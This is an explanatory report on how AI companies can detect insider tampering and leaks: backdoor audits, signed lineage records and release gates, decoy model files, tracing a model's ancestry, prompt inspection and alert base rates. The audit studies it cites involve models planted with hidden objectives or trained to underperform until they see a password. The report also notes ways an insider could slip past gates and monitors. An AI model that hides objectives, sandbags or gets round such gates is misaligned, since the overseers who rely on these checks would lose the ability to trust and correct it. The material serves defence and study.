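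The largest programme on this problem was TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Research teams submitted detection software, and a government laboratory ran it on models the teams had never seen, some clean and some with backdoors. The final report by Reese and colleagues describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models with clean examples for comparison, but the signs of a backdoor are too faint in large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful method in the programme, although it needs far more computing power.

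Neither method solves the problem for large language models. An image trigger might be a coloured patch, but a text trigger can be any phrase, or even a topic. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible triggers three tokens long. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for these models and would take an impractical amount of computing. They also found that methods developed for images needed substantial rework before they were useful on text.

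TrojAI also found what it calls natural trojans. A model that has mostly seen cows in fields may learn to recognise the grass rather than the cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Detection software may flag such a model even though nobody tampered with it. A positive result is therefore a reason for an AI company to examine the training run, but it isn't by itself evidence against the person who ran it.

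The programme assumed that the defender had no access to the training data, because many organisations use models that somebody else built. An AI company investigating its own staff is in a much better position if it has kept the data and the earlier checkpoints. TrojAI's pessimistic conclusions about language models therefore apply most directly to a company that has lost that data and those checkpoints.

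### Detection rates, false alarms and cost

| Test | What the auditor could use | Detection | False alarms | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Answers only | 35.5% of runs with plain chat; 58.0% with the best tool | Not measured; every model had a planted behaviour | 25,000 tokens of agent output per run |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Answers, with a person reviewing | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | Up to two hours of a researcher's time, plus automated tests |
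| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Answers and internal activity | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 160 person-hours |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | The same, plus further training | 2 of 5 models classified correctly | At least 2 of 3 | 80 more person-hours |
| Egler and colleagues, simple audit | Training data and questions to both models | 20.3% | 1% | About $1 |
| Egler and colleagues, all six tools | The same, plus tailored tests | 56.2% | 1% | More than $1; no figure given |
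| Egler and colleagues, pooled audits | Training data and questions to both models | 49.4% | 0% | Roughly $10 for the first ten audits, plus the final one |
| Anthropic, automated search for a hidden objective | Answers, training data and internal activity | 13% for one agent; 42% pooled | Not measured | Not given |
| Minder and colleagues | Internal activity before and after training | Broad aim identified for 91% of models | Not measured | Not given |
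| Kane and colleagues | Further training of the suspect model | 5 of 5 pairs separated | No rate given | Typically 100 training steps per run |

The rates are not directly comparable. When the auditor knows there is something to find, identifying what a model learned is easier than deciding whether anyone tampered with it. Only three of these studies included harmless models and reported how often the auditor wrongly flagged them, and none of the three used more than five harmless models.

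Researchers planted almost all the hidden behaviours in these tests themselves, and real tampering could be easier or harder to find. Some test models probably make detection too easy. Minder and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually strong traces, so success on such models may not carry over to behaviour that develops during broad training. The saboteurs at Anthropic did not try to hide. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model trained to underperform until it sees a password may reveal its abilities more readily than one that underperforms for reasons of its own.

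Other test models are probably harder to audit than most real cases. The opposing team in the UK test trained its models to defeat the auditors, and Taylor and colleagues compare the team to a malicious developer. A careless insider would not do this. For example, the support team that added real complaints to its training data had no reason to teach the model to conceal them, and an auditor who thought to ask about customers might find out quickly.

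A malicious insider's changes to a model could be harder to detect than any of the test cases, because the insider may know which audits the company runs and can try the altered model against them before submitting it. A company could measure this risk by asking a few trusted employees to plant harmless changes in its training runs, without telling the auditors, and counting how many the usual audits find.

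## Records that tie each model version to an approved training run

A behavioural audit cannot show whether anyone approved a training run, such as the engineer's run on marketing copy, so a company needs records of who approved each run. Checking these records does not require judging how a model behaves. The company can therefore catch a backdoor too subtle for any behavioural audit to detect, provided that the run that created it left a trace and lacked approval.

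### What a lineage record contains

Most fields in a lineage record depend on cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that software calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common type, produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size. Changing a single weight in a checkpoint produces a completely different hash, so two people can confirm that they have the same 140-gigabyte file by comparing hashes.

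Suppose a support team has permission to fine-tune a model on public manuals. Its lineage record might look like this:

| Field | Example entry | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Person | An engineer on the support team | Whether that person's account started the job |
| Approver | The head of another team, for "public manuals only" | Whether someone entitled to approve the run did so, and for what purpose |
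| Starting checkpoint | The latest safety-trained version, with its hash | Whether the run really began from that version |
| Data | A folder of 12,000 pages, with its hash | Whether anyone changed the folder after approval |
| Code | A numbered version of the training script | Whether someone altered the script |
| Machines | 8 processors, 2 p.m. to 5 p.m. | Whether the cluster's own log shows the same job |
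| Resulting checkpoint | The new model's hash | Whether the model now in use is the one this run produced |

If a team member adds real customer complaints to the folder, its hash no longer matches the approved one. This check works only if the training software calculates the hash as it reads the data, because an employee who fills in the form by hand could copy the approved folder's hash and train on a different one. The same applies to code. ByteDance accused its intern of altering code that his colleagues' runs used. Software that hashed the code at the start of each run would have recorded a version that nobody had approved.

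The starting checkpoint in one record should be the resulting checkpoint in an earlier one, so an investigator can follow the hashes back to the base model. If a company discovers that a run used stolen or poisoned data, it can also follow the hashes forwards to find every later model it needs to withdraw.

### Comparing approvals with what the cluster did

A small unauthorised run is practically invisible in a company's total computing use. Suppose an engineer fine-tunes a model on 8 processors for 3 hours, which uses 24 processor-hours. A cluster of 100,000 processors supplies 2.4 million processor-hours a day, so the run's share is

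24 / 2,400,000 = 0.00001, or 0.001%.

The run changes total computing use only as much as one broken processor standing idle for a day, so no one could detect it from that total. But the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, logs the run just as it would log one a thousand times larger. If no approval matches the log entry, someone can ask the engineer about it.

Making this comparison systematically is called reconciliation. The company takes its list of approved runs and compares it with the scheduler's log, the storage system's log and the checkpoints that exist on its disks. Several kinds of mismatch deserve a question:

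- A job without an approval may be an unauthorised run, or the engineer may have forgotten the paperwork.
- A checkpoint without a job may have come from a machine outside the scheduler's control, or someone may have deleted the log entry.
- A job that read a restricted folder when its approval names only public data may be an approved run on unapproved data.
- A model in use whose hash appears in no record has an unknown origin, whatever its file name suggests.

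Training runs are easier to check than file transfers like Linwei Ding's at Google, because nobody keeps a list of the transfers employees should be making. A company can require approval for each training run and use software to look for runs that lack it.

However, the scheduler's log may not show what a job did. Researchers often reserve a few processors for an interactive session and type commands as they go. The log might show that someone had 8 processors for an afternoon, but not whether they trained a model, tested one or left the session idle. The storage log may be better evidence here, because a training run must read a starting checkpoint and usually saves a new one.

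Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes similar records for customers who fine-tune models through Bedrock, its AI service. According to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*, starting a fine-tuning job creates a log entry by default. The entry records the starting model, training file, training method, user, account, time and network address. It has no field for an approver, but the user can attach notes, which could include an approval number.

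AWS does not log the upload of a training file unless the customer switches this on and pays for it. Even then, the documented fields include the file's name and size but no hash of its contents. According to the same guide, alerts for Bedrock's other access points will miss activity on this one, so a company might have a working alert for fine-tuning jobs and still miss some of them.

A customer can fill some of these gaps from its own records. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* describes fine-tuning jobs that read their data from the customer's own storage and write results there. If the customer logs access to that storage, it has a second record of the run. Bedrock can also send an alert when a job changes state, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock events* describes delivery as "best effort", so a missing alert does not prove that no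 job ran.

### Signatures and release gates

An insider who can replace a checkpoint may also be able to replace the hash in its record. Digital signatures make this harder. The signer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Changing the file or the hash makes the check fail, and the insider cannot produce a valid new signature without a key that the company trusts.

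A model usually consists of several files, including its weights, its settings and the tokenizer that splits text into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The format lists every file with its hash and puts one signature over the list. When it launched in June 2025, it did not yet include details of training data or hardware, which its developers planned to add, so a company would still need a separate lineage record.

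Secret keys can leak, and a thief can sign anything with a stolen key until someone notices. In *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the open-source signing project Sigstore describes its alternative. The training software obtains a certificate tied to the identity of a person or an automated job, valid just long enough to sign one model. A transparency log then records the signature. Sigstore presents the log as protection against a rogue insider who releases a model as if the company had signed it. But the log only makes the signature visible, so someone at the company still has to watch for unexpected entries.

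*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with it in between. Each fine-tuned version gets its own signature, which extends the chain from the original model.

CoSAI distinguishes claims about a model's integrity from claims about its provenance. An integrity claim means the files have not changed since a named person or system signed them. A provenance claim also describes the process and inputs that produced the model. An engineer with permission to sign models could sign one from an unapproved run, and that model would pass any integrity check. The company therefore needs to check the provenance claim against its list of approved runs, and it should prefer claims signed by the training system to those signed by the engineer.

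A release gate is software that prevents a model from running if it fails these checks. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces one for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. The gate verifies a model's signature before any program that uses the model starts, and blocks the program if verification fails. The gate is stronger than the review rule that someone at xAI bypassed, because an employee in a hurry cannot simply skip it.

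Sigstore introduced this gate as an alpha-stage tool. It checks only programs that carry a certain label when they start, so an insider who controls a program's settings could bypass it by leaving the label off. *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, a 2026 DevConf.CZ conference talk, proposes adding a cluster-wide policy that blocks any program referring to an unsigned model.

The gate also needs to check adapters, because an insider could otherwise load an unapproved adapter alongside an approved base checkpoint. CoSAI suggests that model stores reject any model that comes with components missing from its signed list. A gate inside an AI company could apply the same rule to everything a program loads.

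NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. But developers "almost never" sign and verify AI models, according to the DevConf.CZ talk from June 2026. NVIDIA's signatures are mainly meant to show customers that nobody altered a download. To control insider risk, a company would have to sign the internal checkpoints that its researchers produce every day, which is a much larger job.

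### Decoy model files

Security teams sometimes leave a fake password where only a snooper would look, then wait for someone to try it. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* applies this idea to models. The security team adds a few lines of code to a working model file. When someone loads the file, the code looks up a unique internet address, which triggers an alert. The model otherwise works normally, so the person loading it has no obvious reason to suspect anything.

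The team then gives the file a tempting name, such as NVIDIA's example "super_secret_model", and puts it somewhere authorised staff are unlikely to go. A decoy needs almost no maintenance and, if well placed, produces few false alarms. It can also raise an alert after someone has copied it out of the company, which an internal storage log cannot do. But copying the file does not trigger an alert, and neither does loading it on a machine without internet access.

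The method depends on a weakness in pickle, an older file format that can run hidden code when someone loads a file. NVIDIA itself recommends safer formats such as safetensors. A pickle decoy would stand out at a company that has banned the format. Such a company could instead place an ordinary-looking safetensors file and set the storage system to raise an alert whenever anyone reads it, although opening a copy outside that system would not trigger the alert.

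Decoys are best at exposing people who search for models they should not have. They would not expose the engineer with the marketing model, because that engineer started from a checkpoint they were allowed to use.

### Working out a model's parent from its weights

A checkpoint may have no record because it is older than the record system or because somebody deleted the entry. A hash is little help then, since it can match only exact copies, not a model that has had even one more step of training. Researchers have developed tests that compare the weights themselves.

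One of these tests relies on the arbitrary order of hidden units in a neural network. Each layer contains thousands of these units, and reordering them along with their connections does not change the model's answers. If two models began from different random weights, similar units would be in the same positions only by chance. If unit 500 in one model most resembles unit 500 in the other, and the same is true of nearly every unit, the models almost certainly share an ancestor.

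Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Independence Tests for Language Models* to compare all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. They correctly identified all 69 related pairs, including pairs with a model that had trained on another 750 billion tokens, starting from its parent's weights. An insider could defeat this simple test by shuffling the units. A second version addresses this by comparing two sets of weights that must be shuffled together, and it still worked when the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. Neither version detects distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate another's answers.

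These tests are less useful inside an AI company than their accuracy suggests. Most of a company's checkpoints may descend from a handful of base models, so a test for shared ancestry would often give the same result for approved and unapproved models. The investigator needs to know which checkpoint was the immediate parent. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) reports that its method perfectly separated related from unrelated models on small benchmarks, but also that the score is the same when the two models are swapped and that only other records can show which came first.

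Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, tackled direction by measuring how well each model predicts the datasets that might have gone into its training. For a possible parent A and child B, they calculated for each dataset

δ = average of (log-probability under B − log-probability under A).

If A is B's parent, δ should be clearly positive for the one dataset that turned A into B and near zero for the rest. If A is B's grandparent, δ should be positive for two datasets. If A is B's child, δ should be negative for at least one.

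The researchers built 25 family trees of seven or nine models each. Their main method found the right parent for 74% of models when they had the actual training examples and 56% when they had only similar ones. Random guessing would be right about one time in six. A variant with a tuned threshold reached 84% with the actual examples but only 50% without them. The figures without the actual examples are probably more relevant to an unauthorised run, because an insider may have used data that the investigator has never seen. Both methods assume that the investigator knows every task the models might have been trained on.

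A company can do better with access to all the weights. In the same experiment, the distance between models' weights was enough to recover every parent–child link, but not to show which model was the parent. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, inferred this from the number of extreme weights, which tends to fall during fine-tuning. They recovered 83% to 100% of links with the correct direction in groups of 105 image models, and 79% in a deeper tree of 121. If nobody has tampered with the files' dates, they may show more easily which model came first.

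Once investigators have found the likely parent model, they may want to know what kind of training followed. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models and found that the geometry of the weights can distinguish models that share a base but were trained on different amounts of data or with different methods. This could help an investigator check an employee's account of an unexplained checkpoint.

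The test should be able to return no answer, because its result may become evidence against a person. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool designed on the principle that a false accusation is worse than a missed detection. The tool names a parent model only when its estimated probability is at least 90%, and it reports a tie when two closely related models fit about equally well. In a test on 15 public models, it identified all 13 parents it could have found and raised no false alarms in 107 other comparisons. Even with no errors in 107 independent trials, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. Ties would be much more common among a company's own checkpoints, which may be only a few hours of training apart.

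A company that suspects an outside model is a stolen copy needs to establish whether that model and its own share ancestry, often with access only to the suspect model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of whether the suspect model's answers match those of the company's model more often than unrelated models' answers do. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents tests for a developer that still has its training data and knows the order in which its model was trained on it. These tests require either a great deal of text from the suspect model or the retraining of several models.

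### Runs that leave no record

An administrator who can edit the scheduler's log can remove the evidence of their own run. The usual defence is to copy each entry immediately to a system that another team controls and that accepts additions but not changes. The administrator would then need an accomplice or a way to stop the entry from being written. CoSAI similarly argues that signatures force attackers to compromise several parties, such as the system that trains the model and the one that issues certificates, to hide their involvement.

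The company's records also don't cover training done outside its systems. An employee who copies the weights elsewhere can fine-tune them without leaving an entry in the company's scheduler log. An employee can also pay personally for an outside fine-tuning service and upload the company's data to it. The provider's log would record the user, the training file and the time, but the company would normally need the employee's cooperation or a court order to see it, because it would belong to the employee's account. In both cases, the company's own evidence would be limited to the original copying or upload.

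Inside the company, informal research is probably the biggest obstacle. Suppose researchers start 2,000 runs a day and forget the paperwork for 5% of them. Reconciliation would produce 100 unmatched jobs a day, or 3,000 a month. If one of those is a real violation, investigators must question the owners of 2,999 legitimate jobs to find it, and they will soon stop trying.

A scheduler that refuses any job without a project number would prevent most cases of forgotten paperwork. Standing approvals would make this tolerable for researchers. A team might have permission to do any number of small runs from named checkpoints on named datasets, as long as the results stay in a folder that the release gate rejects. The engineer could still put a false project number on the marketing job, but that would be a false statement, which the data and checkpoint hashes might reveal.

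### Approval by two people

Separation of duties means that no one person controls every step. The person who starts a run cannot approve it, and the person who maintains the logs can do neither. For sensitive actions, a company can require approval from two people, as Anthropic does for access to model weights. A malicious insider must then deceive or recruit a colleague. A second person may also catch careless mistakes, such as customers' addresses in a folder of manuals.

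The protection depends on the second person reading the request. A reviewer who receives fifty requests a day from trusted colleagues is likely to start approving them without reading them. Tying the approval to specific hashes also helps, since otherwise the engineer could swap the data after the review.

If each of the 2,000 daily runs needed five minutes of a second person's attention, the reviews would take about 167 hours a day, the full-time work of 21 people. Waiting for approval may take up even more time, because a three-hour experiment takes a day if the request sits overnight in someone's inbox. If the rule covered only the 1% of runs that use restricted data, start from an unreleased frontier model or produce a model for wider use, the reviews would take 100 minutes a day. The other 99% would rely on standing approvals and reconciliation, and an insider who knew the criteria could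 try to design a run that narrowly avoids them.

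## Monitoring prompts and staff behaviour

A company can require approval for every training run, but staff may send thousands of prompts an hour, too many to approve individually. A prompt that leaks a secret may also look like any other, because it is ordinary text sent by someone entitled to read it. To catch leaks, the company has to inspect the text of prompts or look for unusual behaviour by the people sending them. Both methods involve guesswork, so the company also needs to know how often its alerts are wrong.

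### Where a company can inspect a prompt

The earliest place to check a prompt is the employee's own computer. Microsoft's documentation for its data loss prevention (DLP) software describes a check built into the Edge browser on Windows computers that the employer manages. When an employee tries to send text to a consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini, the software allows or blocks the text according to the employer's policy and logs the result. If the employee tries to use the chatbot in an unsupported browser, the software blocks it and redirects them to Edge. The preview version covered four chatbots. Microsoft's *Inline data security controls (DLP) for more unmanaged GenAI apps* (2025) describes an extension, launched by February 2026, that covers more chatbots and uploaded files.

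A browser check does not cover coding assistants that run in a code editor or terminal. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that Uber runs on more than 7,200 staff computers to cover these tools. Every hour, the software reads the session files saved by assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code and reconstructs what the employee asked, how the assistant reasoned and which tools it used. The software found hundreds of passwords and keys that staff had accidentally sent outside the company, but the hourly check often found them too late. Uber therefore added a second check that can block a prompt before the assistant sends it.

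Companies can also route AI requests through a gateway, a server that sits between their staff and the AI providers. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that PayPal's gateway serves more than 12,000 developers. Developers never receive the providers' access keys, because the gateway adds them to each request. This makes it hard to bypass the gateway when using the company's accounts, although employees can still use personal accounts.

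For projects that handle sensitive data, PayPal's gateway can block a prompt, mask the sensitive parts, or replace them with realistic substitutes and restore the originals in the answer. If the check cannot finish, the gateway does not send the prompt. Substitution works for a customer's name or card number, but it would do little to protect an AI company's training script, because the secret is the method rather than a few replaceable values.

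Li and colleagues object that a gateway records only part of what happened and omits the context on the employee's computer. They also say that gateways cannot handle answers that arrive word by word, but PayPal's does, so that problem seems to depend on the gateway's design.

A provider's business accounts offer a third set of records. For ChatGPT Enterprise, these include time-stamped conversations, uploaded files, users and the assistant's saved memories, according to SecurityWeek. These logs help investigators, but they record text only after it has left the company. Finally, a company that runs its own internal assistant can log each question on the server, along with the documents the assistant retrieved and its answer.

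| Inspection point | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Browser or laptop | Text before it leaves, including text sent to personal accounts | Personal devices; programs the software does not support |
| Network gateway | Requests that pass through it, from any program | Requests that go around it; other activity on the laptop |
| Provider's business logs | Full conversations and uploaded files, with user and time | Personal accounts and other providers |
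| Internal assistant's server | Questions, retrieved documents and answers | What the employee does with the answer |

An employee can defeat all four by photographing the screen with a phone and asking a chatbot to read the picture. Monitoring is therefore much better at catching careless employees than those determined to avoid it.

### How software recognises confidential text

The simplest detectors look for fixed patterns. A US Social Security number has nine digits in groups of three, two and four, and many access keys begin with a known prefix. To reduce false alarms, the software may also require a nearby word such as "passport" or "card". Some detectors look for randomness as well, because generated passwords are less predictable than ordinary words. If p is the share of a string made up by each character, its entropy in bits per character is

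H = −Σ p log₂ p.

A string of identical letters has an entropy of 0, and one that uses 16 characters equally often has an entropy of 4.

Pattern checks work well for access keys. Uber's check, which combined patterns with entropy and ran before prompts were sent, flagged 212 different credentials. Of these, 206 were real, a precision of 97.2%. This figure does not show how many credentials the check missed.

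Fingerprinting recognises text from documents the company already has. One method calculates a hash for every run of, for example, eight consecutive words in a confidential document. A 60-word paragraph contains 53 such runs, and 45 of them still match if an employee changes one word in the middle before pasting it. The method would miss a paragraph that had been completely rewritten, or new code that the software had not yet fingerprinted. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) describes a related method that hides markers in documents so that software can recognise them later.

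A classifier trained on labelled examples uses the surrounding words to distinguish, for instance, a 16-digit payment card number from an order number. A company can also write its rules in plain English and have a language model check each prompt against them, then allow or block it. Of these methods, only the language model has a realistic chance of recognising a secret that an employee has described in their own words.

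### Tests of the detectors

Most published tests measure how well detectors find personal data, and several include Presidio, a free tool based largely on fixed patterns. Its results vary enormously:

- *REDACT* (2026) found that Presidio caught 7% of the most sensitive items, while the language models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 74% and 77%.
- In *PIIBench* (2026), Presidio caught about 13% of items and was right in 15% of its flags. An item counted only if the tool got its exact start, end and type right. Presidio still had the best overall score of the systems tested, which the paper credits to its fixed patterns for structured data such as email addresses.
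- On transcripts of maths lessons, *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found that one version caught about 75% of personal data, but only a quarter of its flags were right. It often mistook mathematical notation for personal details.

OpenAI's detector for personal data, Privacy Filter, beat Presidio on every personal-data test in *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), but failed on text in non-Latin scripts. A company that chose Privacy Filter because it beat Presidio could have almost no protection for text its staff write in Hindi or Korean.

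Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, compared trained classifiers, including one they had built at Cisco. For a fair comparison, they adjusted each detector so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for each type of data. At that setting, Cisco's detector found 97.6% of credit card numbers in one dataset, against 68.5% and 56.8% for two competitors. Cisco's detector found every card, tax and Social Security number in the English examples, but only about 65% in Hindi and Telugu.

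The 0.1% limit applies separately to each of 12 types of data, so the combined rate could be as high as 1.2%. If a company's staff held 100,000 conversations a month, that would mean up to 1,200 false alarms.

The result also depends on who decides what counts as sensitive. When Hsu and Berlin scored the same output against the dataset's original labels instead of the new ones, their detector's success on Social Security numbers fell from 92.3% to 23.7%. Many of the original labels marked a number as sensitive even though nothing in the sentence showed what it was. The new labels seem more sensible, but Hsu and Berlin wrote the definitions behind them and trained their detector on those definitions.

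*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) reports the most relevant test of language models as judges, because it uses prompts to coding assistants. The best model caught 96.5% of the prompts it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 3.0% of the others. With the same written policy, Llama 3.1 8B caught only 64.1% and wrongly stopped 14.7%. The abstract gives a range of 86.4% to 96.5% across four models, which leaves out Llama's result.

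All 927 test prompts were synthetic, and some of the prompts the model should have stopped were attempts to manipulate the detector rather than leaks. The mistakes are probably more informative than the headline rate. False alarms included prompts that asked how to replace access keys but contained no key. Four of the 13 missed prompts contained confidential business information that nobody had marked as confidential. An engineer asking for help with an unreleased training method would write this kind of prompt.

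*SafeGPT* (2026) similarly says that commercial DLP software cannot tell a reference to something proprietary from a harmless mention. None of the personal-data tests measures this ability, so a detector could find every card number in them and still let through a complete description of how a company trains its best model.

A low false positive rate on one kind of text may also not hold for another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested detectors for prompt injection, a different task. One detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but in two tests on output from software tools it wrongly flagged 30.1% and 66.9%. Coding assistants send a lot of such output along with the employee's own words, so a company should measure the false positive rate on its own traffic before trusting a vendor's figure.

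### Permissions and query logs in internal assistants

An internal assistant that searches with its own broad permissions can reveal a restricted legal memo to any employee who asks a relevant question. The safe design limits each search to documents the employee could open, so the memo never reaches the model.

A common shortcut is to retrieve the most relevant documents first and check permissions afterwards. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of this research, cites a test in which this order exposed restricted text in 86.1% of queries. The figure measures what the system retrieved, not what it showed the user, so the rate of actual leaks may be lower. But retrieved text can still end up in a log or, if the permission check fails, in the answer.

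*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that an assistant posting its answer in a group chat must check the permissions of everyone in the chat, not only those of the person who asked. It extends this rule to fine-tuned models, which a person may use only if they are allowed to see all the data used for fine-tuning. Only staff entitled to read every complaint could then use the model that the support team trained on real customer complaints. The rule is strict, but document permissions alone don't stop a model from revealing its training data to people who can't open the original files.

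Having a language model decide who may see what is much less reliable. *ARBITER* (2025) reports 85% accuracy for such a system and says it is not ready for deployment. An error in about one case in seven would be unacceptable for legal memos. Existing access lists are safer if they are correct, but *SoK* (2026) notes that staff in many organisations can open all stored documents. An assistant that applies those permissions will still reveal the memo if its owner shared it with the whole company.

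Query logs can help to find both bad permissions and bad intentions. A reviewer could look for:

- questions about projects that the employee does not work on;
- repeated attempts to open documents that the system refused to show;
- series of small questions whose answers together reconstruct a restricted document;
- a sudden rise in retrieved documents shortly before someone resigns.

Individual questions may reveal little about why someone is asking. The meeting-room queries that prosecutors attribute to Abdulrahman Alfozan could have come from anyone planning a visit. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, 2026) shows that a pattern across several queries can expose an attack even when each query looks harmless. In controlled tests, Nayan's detector caught 99.98% of attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, with no false alarms, but those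 attempts came from a few known families of methods. Employees' questions are far more varied, and a curious new employee may ask about a wide range of subjects.

### Behaviour analytics

Behaviour analytics looks for departures from a person's usual activity. The software builds a baseline from past records, such as login times, file downloads and websites visited, then measures how far each new day differs from it. A simple score is

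z = (today's count − usual average) / usual standard deviation.

If an employee downloads an average of 20 files a day with a standard deviation of 5, a day with 60 downloads is 8 standard deviations above the average. More complex systems learn the usual order of a person's actions. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025), for example, trains a model only on normal activity and treats sequences that differ from it as suspicious.

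Comparing people's behaviour with their own baseline has two obvious weaknesses. It can flag innocent people, whose habits change when they join a project or face a deadline, as often happens in AI research. It can also miss someone who copies a few files every day from their first week, because their baseline will include the theft. Theft can be gradual, as when Linwei Ding spread his uploads from Google over nearly a year.

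Much of the research uses data from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme, which simulated the computer logs of an invented organisation. A widely used version, r4.2, covers 1,000 employees, 70 of them malicious, over 17 months from January 2010. On this version, *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) cut false alarms from about 80 a day to about 6 by requiring several kinds of evidence, including emails and sequences of actions. That is a large improvement, but it still leaves about 1,600 false alarms in a year of 250 working days.

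These results may not transfer to a real company. The paper on the hybrid framework calls the CERT data real, but the simulation's designers invented both the normal behaviour and the crimes. *Chimera* (2025) argues that detectors developed without realistic data often produce many false alarms and generalise poorly. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) says the CERT data contains no Slack threads, work tickets or descriptions of code changes, which make up much of a modern technology company's logs. The CERT data also predates chatbots, so it contains no prompts.

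The data also has far too many malicious insiders, at 7% of employees. A company of 3,000 people with three violators would have a rate of 0.1%, which is 70 times lower.

Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025), in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, used a more realistic threat rate of 1% of log entries. They had Claude Sonnet 3.7 write the logs, then asked it and GPT-4o to find the threats. Claude did better on nearly every measure and raised fewer false alarms, but may have had an advantage in recognising patterns it had written.

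### How many alerts are real

The rarity of violations matters so much because the innocent employees vastly outnumber the violators. Suppose a company has N employees and a share b of them, the base rate, are violators. A detector that catches a share s of violators flags sbN of them. If it also flags a share f of innocent employees, its false positive rate, it adds f(1 − b)N false alerts. N cancels out, so the share of alerts that are real is

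sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

With 3 violators among 3,000 employees, b is 0.001. A detector with s = 90% and f = 1% would catch 2.7 violators on average and flag about 30 innocent people:

2.7 / (2.7 + 30) ≈ 0.08.

Only 8% of the people the detector flags are violators, even though it wrongly flags just 1% of innocent employees. For half the alerts to be real, that false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

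Repeated monitoring makes this worse. If each innocent employee had an independent 1% chance of triggering an alert every month, about 11% of them, or 340 people, would trigger at least one in a year. In practice, the same few people would probably trigger many of the alerts because their work is unusual. Fewer people would then be affected, but those few would be treated more unfairly.

A second signal can change the picture dramatically. Suppose the company investigates only people whom a second detector also flags, and this detector has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently. It would confirm 90% of the 2.7 violators and 1% of the 30 innocent people:

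2.43 / (2.43 + 0.30) ≈ 0.89.

Now 89% of alerts are real. The price is that the company catches 81% of violators instead of 90%.

Independence is hard to achieve, however. A researcher working late before a deadline may log in at odd hours and download many files, setting off both detectors for the same innocent reason. If 30% of the innocent people flagged by the first detector also trigger the second, about nine innocent people remain flagged, and only 21% of alerts are real. A better second signal would come from a different kind of evidence, such as a document fingerprint found in a prompt to a personal account.

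Security teams combine signals in a similar way through risk-based alerting, which adds up weak signs about a person or computer and sends the highest-scoring cases for review. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, cite one organisation where the share of real alerts reportedly rose from 7% to 33%. They also ran the first systematic test of the method, using eight sets of alerts. The method ranked a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for ranking by severity alone. But the alerts concerned attacks on computer networks, mostly in test environments. An insider using their own account for something close to normal work may trigger far fewer signs.

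A company can also monitor groups in which violations are more common. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings et al., 2026) cites a figure from DTEX, an insider-risk software vendor, that 15% of departing employees took sensitive intellectual property. That may well be too high, but even if only 1% did, 48% of the original detector's alerts about departing employees would be correct, instead of 8%.

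Careless pasting is much more common than theft, which also makes alerts about prompts more likely to be correct. In Park and colleagues' test, about 40% of the prompts were sensitive, and the model was right about 95% of the prompts it stopped. If only 2.6% of prompts were sensitive, which is close to the share one security company counted in workplace traffic, the model would be right about 46% of the prompts it stopped. An employee who receives a wrong warning about a prompt loses a few seconds, but one wrongly suspected of theft may face an investigation. The company should therefore require much stronger evidence for alerts about theft.

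Results from working systems vary widely. Analysts at Uber judged 34% of the alerts about staff sessions with AI agents to be real, 49% false, and 17% real but harmless. The harmless ones came mainly from the company's own security testers. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers graded 80.1% of 1,088 alerts as correct. Those alerts covered cyberattacks in general rather than insiders, and customers graded only some of the alerts they received, so Uber's figures are probably the better guide for an AI company.

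### OpenAI's search for press leaks

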